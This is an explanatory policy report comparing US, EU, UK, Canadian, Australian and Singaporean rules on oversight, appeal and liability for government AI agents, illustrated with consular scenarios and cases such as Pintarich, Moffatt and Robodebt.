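The memorandum doesn't mention AI agents by name, but it suits them fairly well because it covers actions as well as decisions. One risk it describes is an application that "silently declines to take an action", such as an agent that leaves a traveller's message unanswered. Enforcement is weaker because no outside regulator checks compliance, and Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. However, an agency must stop using AI that doesn't comply, and OMB can ask for its records.

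### What US agencies reported after the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the replies and published inventories of the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses. Several others, including the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an updated inventory.

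The State Department had retired one high-impact use after a pilot. Its other two met some of the requirements, but neither inventory entry mentioned an appeal process. The department may have one that it didn't list, but a person who wanted to challenge a result could not have learned how from the inventory.

Other agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may well be correct, since a tool that searches records is rarely the principal basis for a decision. But each agency classifies its own tools and benefits from a lower classification.

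The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, took a similar view of hiring in August 2026. It advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Hiring is on the list of presumed high-impact uses, so this advice depends on the AI not being a principal basis for the decision. A foreign ministry could make the same argument about an agent that summarises visa files, even if officials almost always follow its summaries.

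### The GDPR's limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The regulation also applies in member states' consulates abroad.

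A consulate could rarely rely on a contract to justify an agent's decisions, and according to the GDPR's preamble, consent is unlikely to be freely given when one side is a public authority. A ministry would therefore usually need a law that authorises the agent's decisions and protects the people affected. Under the contract and consent exceptions, those people must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

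Human review has a different effect in the EU than in the United States. If an official is meaningfully involved, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The Dutch data protection authority issued guidance on meaningful involvement in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. An official who reads only the agent's summary would not meet that standard.

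The EU's highest court has also limited the use of token human reviewers. It ruled in 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation to refuse an application might count as an automated decision if officials nearly always accept it.

Data protection authorities enforce Article 22 of the GDPR, and people can also go to court. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed amendments to the GDPR, so its wording may change. For now, Article 22 is easier to apply to an agent that makes one clear decision than to one that takes many small steps, because each step may look too minor to be a significant decision. For example, an agent might ask for another document, move an application down the queue and then close it.

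### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people qualify for essential public assistance benefits and services, and helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. The list also includes classifying emergency calls and deciding which emergency services to send first.

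An agent that assesses visa applications is therefore likely to be high-risk. Passports for a country's own citizens are not on the list, so an agent that handles emergency travel documents would be high-risk only if this work counted as an essential public assistance service, which is debatable. A consular crisis line is also hard to classify because it receives emergency calls but doesn't normally send ambulances or police.

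A listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if the AI performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people. Checking that a form is complete seems like a narrow procedural task, but the exception is much harder to justify if the agent then rejects the form.

The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. They were originally due in August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the delay to industry pressure and concern that the EU would not have its guidance ready in time. The European Disability Forum objected that the amendments also removed several obligations for companies and authorities, according to EPR's *European Parliament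 adopts AI Act Simplification Position*. Public authorities may have longer for older systems, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to make those systems comply, unless the systems' design changed significantly.

Article 14 contains the main rule on human oversight. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
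- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and level of autonomy. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate.

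The EU AI Act requires public bodies to assign human oversight of high-risk AI systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Many public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system, and must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. National authorities will enforce these duties, but each country decides how far it can fine its own public bodies.

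Article 14 is the only one of these binding rules to mention automation bias, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Some of the abilities it lists for human overseers are less useful when the system is an agent. An official can reverse a draft refusal, but a stop button is of little use when an agent can cancel a passport in seconds.

A ministry may take on the supplier's duties under the Act if it gives a general-purpose agent a new, high-risk purpose. This could happen if the ministry buys an agent for office work and an employee sets it up to assess visa applications. A ministry that lets employees build their own agents, as the State Department plans to do, would therefore have to keep track of what each one is for.

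### The UK's more permissive law

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. UK law now generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if the organisation puts safeguards in place.

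*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) lists safeguards that require the organisation to tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that the reviewer needs the authority, competence and discretion to change the outcome. This intervention comes after the decision, whereas human involvement while the organisation is making the decision determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply.

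Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information and biometric data used to identify someone. For example, the general permission would probably not cover a British consular AI agent's decision on a travel document if the agent used facial recognition to match the applicant to her old passport photo. It probably would cover the decision if the agent only checked whether she had paid the fee.

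Critics quoted in *Unequal Uncertainty* argue that the new rules are ambiguous and reward token human involvement. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* identifies a related problem with systems that sort cases so that people review only some of them. If an agent rejects 1,000 applications and officials review only the 100 least certain rejections, the other 900 seem to be automated decisions, regardless of how the office describes its process.

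Ministers can define meaningful human involvement by regulation. The ICO, which enforces the law, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026). The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to follow new rules on handling data protection complaints, as Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains.

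Central government departments must also follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, an internal rule that requires them to publish how a tool works if it significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The FCDO's record of its mailbox tool, for example, usefully disclosed how often the main classifier was wrong. But the standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy or give anyone a right to appeal.

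### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has the most detailed internal rule, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers systems that make or assist administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to simple rules-based software as well as AI, so it could apply to a system like the American passport module. It also covers pilots that affect real people, which can be exempt in the United States.

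Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if a system doesn't make the final decision. The system only needs to produce a summary or score that an officer sees while deciding. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that the directive may extend to AI agents.

Before launch, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The 2023 text of the directive sets these requirements:

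| | Levels I and II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|
| Typical effects | Brief or short-term, and usually reversible | Difficult or impossible to reverse |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | A person must decide |
| Approval to operate | None specified | Head of the department (III) or Treasury Board (IV) |

Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to increase transparency and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the requirement for a human decision at the top two impact levels and proposed that departments record complaints and all human overrides of the system. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public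 Sector*.

A system's score on the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* determines how much human involvement it needs. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their maximum, the risk score falls by 15%. Level III begins at 51% of the maximum risk score.

If a travel-document agent scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum, it is at Level III and an official must make each final decision. If the department then earns 62 points for safeguards, just over 80% of the maximum, the agent's risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%. That puts it at Level II, where it may decide alone. The department can earn safeguard points for documents and consultations that may not make a mistaken refusal any easier to reverse, though good safeguards do make a system safer.

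Departments that don't know the answer to a question must also choose the lowest-scoring option, which can lower the score when the question is about risk. A cautious department would find out the answer before relying on a result close to a boundary.

The secretariat oversees compliance. The 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to impose consequences under Canada's financial administration law, but the November 2024 draft left out the section on consequences.

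### Guidance written for agents

Canada's separate guide on agents is advisory. It recommends that departments check whether the directive applies to an agent before using it, and name a person who remains accountable for what it does. It also recommends a stop switch outside the agent's control, and pausing or deactivating the agent if the accountable person leaves, unless someone else formally takes over. These recommendations fill a gap, because an impact assessment done before launch doesn't settle what to do when the accountable person later changes jobs.

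Australia added guidance on AI agents to its AI technical standard on 4 June 2026. According to the government's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026), the addendum covers an agent's design, data and memory, testing, monitoring and safe shutdown. Authorised staff should be able to watch the system in real time, change what it does and stop it. The agency describes this as continuous supervision in its announcement, but it also accepts the looser "human out of the loop" arrangement. The addendum sets out best practice and creates no right of appeal.

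Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life and help users behave responsibly. Limiting risks in advance is similar to Canada's principle of bounded autonomy. The framework is written for organisations in general, so a ministry would have to add public-law duties, such as giving reasons for decisions.

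The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Status | When it applies | Human role | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binds agencies | AI is a principal basis for a serious decision or action | Suitable oversight, and review or appeal when appropriate | The agency and OMB |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Law | A significant decision is solely automated | Required unless an exception applies | Data protection authorities and courts |
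| EU AI Act | Law, from December 2027 for listed uses | The system has a high-risk purpose | A trained person can override or stop it | National authorities |
| UK data protection law | Law | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Intervention available afterwards | ICO and courts |
| UK transparency standard | Binds central departments | A tool influences decisions or deals with the public | None required | Central government |
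| Canada's directive | Binds departments | A system makes or assists an administrative decision | A person decides at Levels III and IV | Treasury Board |
| Canadian, Australian and Singaporean guidance on agents | Advice | An organisation uses an agent | Checkpoints, monitoring and a way to stop it | Nobody |

### National security and foreign affairs

Most consular and visa work falls outside the national security exemptions, even though foreign ministries do it. The criteria for these exemptions differ between countries, so the same agent could be exempt in one country and not in another.

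The US memorandum M-25-21 excludes AI that is part of a "national security system". Federal law defines this mainly as a system used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or one that handles information classified for defence or foreign policy reasons. StateChat is authorised for sensitive but unclassified material, so it doesn't appear to be such a system. An AI passport agent normally wouldn't be one either. If the department ran the agent on a classified network, the memorandum might no longer apply, even though the traveller would face the same problem.

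The minimum practices also don't apply to the intelligence agencies, which include the State Department's intelligence bureau but not its consular bureau. President Trump has pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The more work a ministry moves into exempt systems, the less the public will learn about its AI from the published inventories.

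US agencies normally have to consult the public before they make a rule, but not if the rule involves a foreign affairs function. In March 2025 Secretary Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control who enters and leaves the country are such a function. This could let the State Department change visa rules without consultation, but it doesn't exempt visa software from M-25-21, which lists immigration and travel approval as high-impact uses.

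Canada also exempts national security systems from its directive, but the government asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as much of the directive as they can without harming security. For example, a department could test a visa system for bias while keeping some of the system's details secret. Outside this exemption, the directive protects non-Canadians abroad as well as citizens, so it covers foreign visa applicants.

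The EU's exemptions from its AI and data protection rules depend on purpose. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exclusion shouldn't cover a visa system that also searches for security threats, because security isn't its only purpose. The GDPR excludes member states' work under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which includes joint sanctions or a peace mission but not replacing a tourist's passport.

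The UK's law enforcement and intelligence regimes allow broad exemptions where applying the safeguards would harm national security, public safety or the fight against crime, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. General data protection law also has a national security exemption. A ministry might use that exemption to withhold its reasons for refusing a document to a suspected spy, but it would be hard to justify using it in every routine case, such as replacing a lost passport.

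### One rejected application under three sets of rules

Suppose the traveller with the stolen passport and the Thursday flight applies online on Monday for an emergency travel document and uploads a photo of a police report in the local language. The consulate's AI agent decides that the photo isn't a police report, rejects her application as incomplete and closes the case without any official seeing it.

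**Canada.** The directive very probably applies, because the agent interpreted a document, which takes judgement, and its rejection affected her interests. The consulate might argue that this was a clerical task, like checking for empty fields, which the directive doesn't cover. That would be a good argument if the agent had found no attachment and asked her to add one.

The result then depends on the system's level. At Level III, an official must make the final decision, so the agent was not allowed to reject her alone. At Level II, the agent was allowed to reject her, but the consulate must explain the decision in plain language and tell her how to challenge it. The level is set for the whole system, so her flight on Thursday doesn't raise it.

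**United States.** The State Department should presume that the agent is high-impact, because the agent's output was the only basis for the rejection and affected her ability to apply for what is probably a critical service. The department would then have to show that it had tested the agent, ideally on photographed police reports in many languages, and offer her a timely human review if it considers one appropriate.

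If the agent is part of a small certified pilot, the department has to follow the memorandum's requirements only where practicable. The department should give people a chance to opt out if possible, but someone who needs a document urgently may accept whatever seems fastest. If the department ignores the memorandum, they can complain, but the memorandum itself gives them no right to sue.

**European Union.** If she is Dutch, the main question under the GDPR is whether the rejection affected her significantly. It seems to have done so, because the ministry closed her case three days before her flight and she may not find out until it is too late. The ministry could respond that it only asked for a better photo and that she can apply again. If the effect is significant, the rejection is unlawful unless a law authorises the ministry to automate it or another exception applies.

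The AI Act wouldn't help her yet. Even after December 2027, the ministry could argue that emergency travel documents are not on the high-risk list. The GDPR gives her stronger rights, but it generally allows an organisation a month to respond to a request. The American memorandum calls only for a "timely" review, and the Canadian directive's 2023 text sets no deadline for one.

So none of the three sets of rules guarantees that an official will look at her case before Thursday. The consulate could solve most of the problem by not letting the agent reject or close applications. If the agent couldn't read the report, it could ask her for a clearer photo and pass the case to an official at the same time, because her flight is so soon.

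## Who is responsible for an agent's error, and how is it put right?

The public body that runs an agent should answer to the people the agent harms, and a named official should have the duty and the power to put the error right. In practice, a court may cancel a bad decision without awarding money, and compensation can take years. The body also has to find the people harmed before it can help them, which depends heavily on what it recorded before anyone complained.

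### From one complaint to 400 files

In a hypothetical passport office, an agent handles 40 lost-passport cases a day. After a software update, it sometimes picks the wrong record when two citizens have the same name. Ten working days later, border staff stop a man whose passport the agent cancelled by mistake. The agent has cancelled 400 passports since the update.

The man's phone call is the office's first warning. If the person who answers treats the error as a one-off, they will restore his passport and close the case, and the agent will keep running. Any report of a wrong cancellation should therefore also go to the official in charge of the agent.

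That official then withdraws the agent's permission to cancel passports. Switching off the whole agent would be simpler, but could strand travellers whose old passports the agent has cancelled and whose new ones it hasn't yet sent to the printer. Either way, staff need a list of half-finished cases so they can take over.

Next, the office has to find everyone affected. It could search only for cancellations where two people had the same name, but that assumes it has understood the fault. Checking all 400 cancellations against the original messages, at ten minutes each, would take about 67 hours. The full check is worth doing because each wrong cancellation leaves one person with a passport that no longer works and lets a thief keep using another person's stolen passport.

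The office restores the first passport, cancels the second and asks foreign border authorities to confirm both changes. It also writes to everyone affected, including people who haven't noticed the error because they aren't travelling. The letter needs to explain what happened, what to show at a border, how to reach a person and how to claim costs.

People who dispute the outcome should be able to appeal to an official who had no part in the original case. If a woman denies the office's claim that she reported her passport lost, for example, the official should start from her message rather than the agent's account of it. Legal rights to such a review vary, but an office can offer one even where the law doesn't require it.

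To get compensation, the man at the border should have to show only that the office wrongly cancelled his passport and what he lost as a result, because he cannot find out whether the model, the update or a careless approval caused the error.

### The employee, the owner and the public body

Amy Ritualo told FedScoop that US State Department employees are to be responsible for what their agents do. She also wants the department to be able to monitor what an agent decides and why. Holding employees responsible is reasonable when a diplomat builds an agent to file leave slips, but harder to defend when a consular officer uses an agent that other people bought, configured and updated.

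Canada's guide makes a named owner accountable, and the Government of Canada also wants a delegate to cover absences and a written procedure for escalating problems. Australia's foreign ministry has a similar role. DFAT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* says that each AI use has an "Accountable Use Case Owner". The main advantage of naming an owner in advance is that the person who takes a call about an error knows whom to contact.

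Naming an internal owner for the agent doesn't determine who pays for its errors. A person outside the ministry will normally bring a case against the ministry or its minister. The agent can't be the defendant because it has no legal personality and no money. The supplier may be liable to the ministry under their contract, but the traveller isn't a party to that contract. It would be fairer for the ministry to compensate her first and then try to recover the cost from the supplier.

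In guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, six cyber security agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. This helps prevent arguments between departments after something goes wrong, but it doesn't give the traveller a legal claim.

In the United States, a person harmed by an AI agent's error at a consulate may have no legal claim to compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for negligence, excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation or in a foreign country. These exclusions cover much of what could go wrong in a consulate. Australia has a discretionary scheme that lets departments pay people harmed by defective administration even when the law doesn't require it. Any foreign ministry that gives an agent serious powers abroad would do well to set up a similar scheme.

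### Does blame fall on the person with the least control?

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing situation they had little practice in handling.

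An official who approves an agent's work is exposed to blame for its errors because their name is on the approval, even though they didn't choose the model, set its permissions or decide how many cases to review each day.

In a British extradition appeal, the Crown Prosecution Service cited court cases that did not exist. According to Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk*, the service accepted that generative AI had probably invented them, but maintained that the true cause was the reviewing lawyer's failure to check them.

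The service had a point, because lawyers can look up a citation in minutes and had a duty to do so long before AI. Elish's objection is weaker when checking is quick, the evidence is available and the task is part of the person's ordinary job. It is much stronger when an official has two minutes to approve a passport cancellation and sees only the agent's summary. Even the extradition case raises the question of why the service had no other check to catch an invented citation.

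A good argument for making one person responsible for an agent's errors is that if everyone is partly responsible, nobody acts. That person needn't be the reviewer. A ministry can choose by asking who could have refused to launch the agent, reduced its permissions or slowed its queue. A consular officer usually couldn't have done any of these. The head of the passport service probably could, and is a better choice.

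Blame also affects how soon an office learns about errors. Staff who expect to be punished for approving a wrong cancellation have a reason to correct it quietly when someone complains, so the other 399 files can go unchecked. The ministry can still discipline staff who approve cases without opening them, but it should treat a prompt report of an honest mistake as a service to the people the agent has harmed.

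### Is a computer-generated letter a decision?

A person can hold a public body to a decision only if the body has made one. The leading case on this point is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. He asked the office to waive the interest. After speaking to him, a tax officer entered some details into a template, and software generated a letter that the officer did not read before it went out. The office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid that amount on the last day.

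If the letter counted as a decision, it had saved Pintarich about A$318,000. But the tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and then waived only a very small part of the interest. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Pintarich argued that this later decision was invalid because the office had already used its power to waive the interest.

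All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but two of them still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision requires both a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

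The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that this idea of a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The officer had the authority, the letter looked like a decision and Pintarich had no reason to doubt it. Kerr argued that an office should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its employee was thinking. He also worried about the bank, which had lent money relying on the letter. The majority expected such situations to be rare, but Kerr doubted it.

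In October 2018, Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). A senior tax official called the office's refusal to waive the interest "a bad look", and a journal article on the case, *‘It is a bad look’*, takes its title from that remark.

The software in Pintarich's case was an ordinary letter template, but the problem is more serious with an agent, which can write and send a letter with no official involved. Suppose an agent tells a traveller that the consulate has approved her emergency travel document, and the consulate then refuses the document. By the majority's reasoning, the consulate could argue that nobody had made a decision. By the same reasoning, if an agent cancels a passport and nobody has decided to cancel it, the passport may still be valid in law, but its holder could be stopped at a border post where the screen shows it as cancelled.

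*Pintarich* has limits as a precedent. The majority accepted that their test might not suit every legal question, and both sides had agreed that waiving interest required a decision. Parliament can also change the rule by statute, as in Australia's business names law, which treats certain computer outputs as an agency's own decisions. A government that gives agents real powers should pass such a law first, so that people can rely on what an agent tells them and challenge it when it is wrong.

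### What Air Canada's chatbot means for governments

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility in a different way, by arguing that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares in November 2022. It said Moffatt could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. But a page the chatbot linked to ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

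In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) found the airline liable for its chatbot's negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Users could easily have trusted New York's MyCity chatbot in the same way, because it cited official pages while contradicting them.

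*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weaker guide for public bodies than its fame suggests. It was decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose decisions don't bind other courts. In a mailing-list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially.

Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, but a citizen asking a ministry for information isn't a customer. An airline can also give a discount to anyone it likes, while a ministry generally can't grant what the law forbids.

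The US Supreme Court applied that principle in 1990, in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*. A retired Navy employee had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Government staff gave him an outdated answer, he earned too much, and he lost six months of payments. The court ruled that he couldn't recover them, because no official's mistake can authorise spending that Congress has not approved. Someone who lost payments after a government chatbot gave them last year's limit probably couldn't recover the money either.

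*Moffatt* is therefore useful against a ministry that tries to treat its chatbot as a separate party, but it does not show that the ministry would have to pay.

### Newer rulings on government software

A New Zealand court has taken a broader view of what people can challenge than the majority in *Pintarich*. Allan Yorston complained that Ministry of Justice software had produced an inaccurate report of his criminal convictions. The system had confused conviction dates with sentence dates, so it got the number of convictions wrong. The lower court found nothing to review because producing the report was essentially mechanical.

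Cull (2026) reports that in *Yorston v Attorney General*, the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal because the ministry had already corrected the errors, but disagreed about the mechanical process. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2026) later described this as a finding that people can challenge the production of such reports in court. In *Automation under review* (2026), the law firm Simpson Grierson more cautiously notes that the Court of Appeal didn't have to settle the point and left it open for future cases.

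The software wasn't AI, but the court's reasoning suits agents well. According to Simpson Grierson, the court treated the ministry as responsible for the system's accuracy because the ministry adopted, managed and controlled it. No one had to identify an official who had made a decision. The case also shows why correcting a record may not be enough, since deleting the faulty column from the report doesn't inform an employer who has already read it. Yorston said that others had relied on the wrong report in later court proceedings and in his applications for jobs and contracts.

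In the largest case so far in which AI helped select who would lose money, the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million, in April 2025. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office, had used ChatGPT to identify grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the Miami Herald, one of them testified that he had not defined "DEI" in his prompts and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it.

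In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ruled in May that the terminations were unlawful because they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE's staff had no legal power over the grants. The third ground matters most for agents. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the endowment's acting chair had formally cancelled the grants, relying on information from subordinates. McMahon nevertheless found that DOGE's staff had exercised the decisive authority. A ministry whose officials sign whatever an agent proposes could face the same question about who really decided.

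The government's use of ChatGPT gave it no defence, but did not by itself make the terminations unlawful. The government would presumably also have lost if officials had sorted the grants by hand on the same basis.

The judge granted only a partial remedy, ordering the government to withdraw the termination letters but not to pay immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. Earlier in the litigation, the court had taken the view that only the Court of Federal Claims could order payment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. One plaintiff, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had a $60,000 grant for the year from May 2025, but that year was over by the time she won. She says the endowment had required her to take the year off work.

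Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, discussed in a lecture where judicial review is and isn't yet suited to examining AI and automated decisions. One difficulty is that a court usually looks at one person's case, while a faulty system may have mistreated thousands of people who never sued. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example of how a faulty system can harm many people.

### Robodebt

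Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments in Australia. It used simple arithmetic and no AI. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on it. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period, and treated the average as their actual income for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Her annual earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight.

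| During the 13 fortnights on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Total benefit due | A$6,500 | A$650 |

She was entitled to the A$6,500 she received, but the calculation shows a debt of A$5,850. To disprove the debt, she would have to find payslips that might be several years old. Until the scheme began, staff would normally have looked into such a mismatch before asking for money.

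The government piloted Robodebt in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but kept using the method. Tribunal decisions at that level were not public, so other people whose debts were calculated the same way didn't learn of the ruling. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case in the Federal Court.

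In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, a decade after the pilot, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

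Much of this could happen again with an agent. An office can correct the case of each person who complains and leave the system running, as the department did after Carney's ruling. It can also make people disprove a result that it never established. A passport agent does much the same when it rejects an applicant because her details don't match, then tells her to prove who she is. The remedy is to treat every successful appeal as evidence that the system may be faulty, and to have someone decide within days whether to pause it.

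An agent's errors would be harder to correct than Robodebt's in one respect. Robodebt applied the same formula every time, so the government could identify the debts that relied on income averaging. If an agent's results varied, searching for one pattern could miss some of the people the agent harmed.

### Making errors recoverable

Recovering from an agent's error depends heavily on the log, because the agent may act differently if staff run the same case again to find out what happened. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends keeping agents in isolated environments where they can't write to logs. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over an agent could remove the evidence.

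The log also needs enough detail to put an error right, which can conflict with privacy. The Government of Canada advises departments to log the type of input an agent gives a tool, and to keep the actual values only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires it. Logging only the type is sensible when an agent searches for opening hours, but if it cancels a passport, an entry that says only "a passport number" doesn't identify whose passport it was. For serious actions, an office should log the actual value and the previous state of the record, and restrict who can read them.

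Canada's external stop control is most dependable if it doesn't rely on the agent to stop itself. The office could revoke the agent's digital keys, so that the passport register rejects anything it sends. How quickly the office must be able to do this depends on the agent. The one in the invented office handles about five cases an hour, so stopping it in a minute instead of an hour would spare about five people, while noticing the fault a day earlier would spare 40. But an agent that can text 10,000 people in a minute should have a limit on how many messages it can send before a person checks them.

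If the office restored the whole register from a backup made before the update, it would undo the wrong cancellations but also erase every genuine report of theft since then. Staff need a way to reverse individual changes, and they should practise it on a copy of the register. For example, they could cancel 50 test passports, restore them and measure how long it takes. The Government of Canada suggests that managers measure the time to pause, the time to fix and the number of affected cases. They should also measure the time to detect a fault.

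Some errors cannot be undone. If an agent tells a violent father which hotel his daughter is staying in, deleting the email from the ministry's system does not undo the disclosure. Without waiting for an investigation into the cause, the consulate has to warn her at once, help her move, and tell the local police if that is safe for her. It also has to find out right away whether the agent disclosed anyone else's location.

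A missed flight is less dangerous, and money can make up for more of the harm. The consulate can issue the document the same day, write to the airline and pay for a new ticket and a hotel, but if a daughter has missed her mother's funeral, it can't undo that. For acts that can't be undone, the Government of Canada recommends previews, human approval and prepared ways to withdraw, adjust or notify. Only the preview and the approval could have protected the daughter, because they come before the email is sent.

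### What auditors, inventories and contracts reveal

People outside government often can't tell that software was involved in a decision, let alone which software. Public inventories of AI use are meant to help, but they have gaps. A 2022 law requires US federal agencies to publish one every year. The Small Business Administration published its first in March 2026, two months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* (2026). The agency had used AI since at least 2021, when it introduced a tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes.

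Officials told the Government Accountability Office that, by March 2025, they had paused, retired or never started each of the 21 uses on an internal list from 2024. The late inventory is therefore less alarming for today's applicants, but not for a business owner who applied for a pandemic loan in 2021 and could not have found the fraud tool on any public list.

Another gap comes from how agencies define AI. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade publishes a statement about its AI, but excludes automation that follows fixed rules, which it manages separately. A scheme like Robodebt, which followed fixed rules, would not appear in such a statement.

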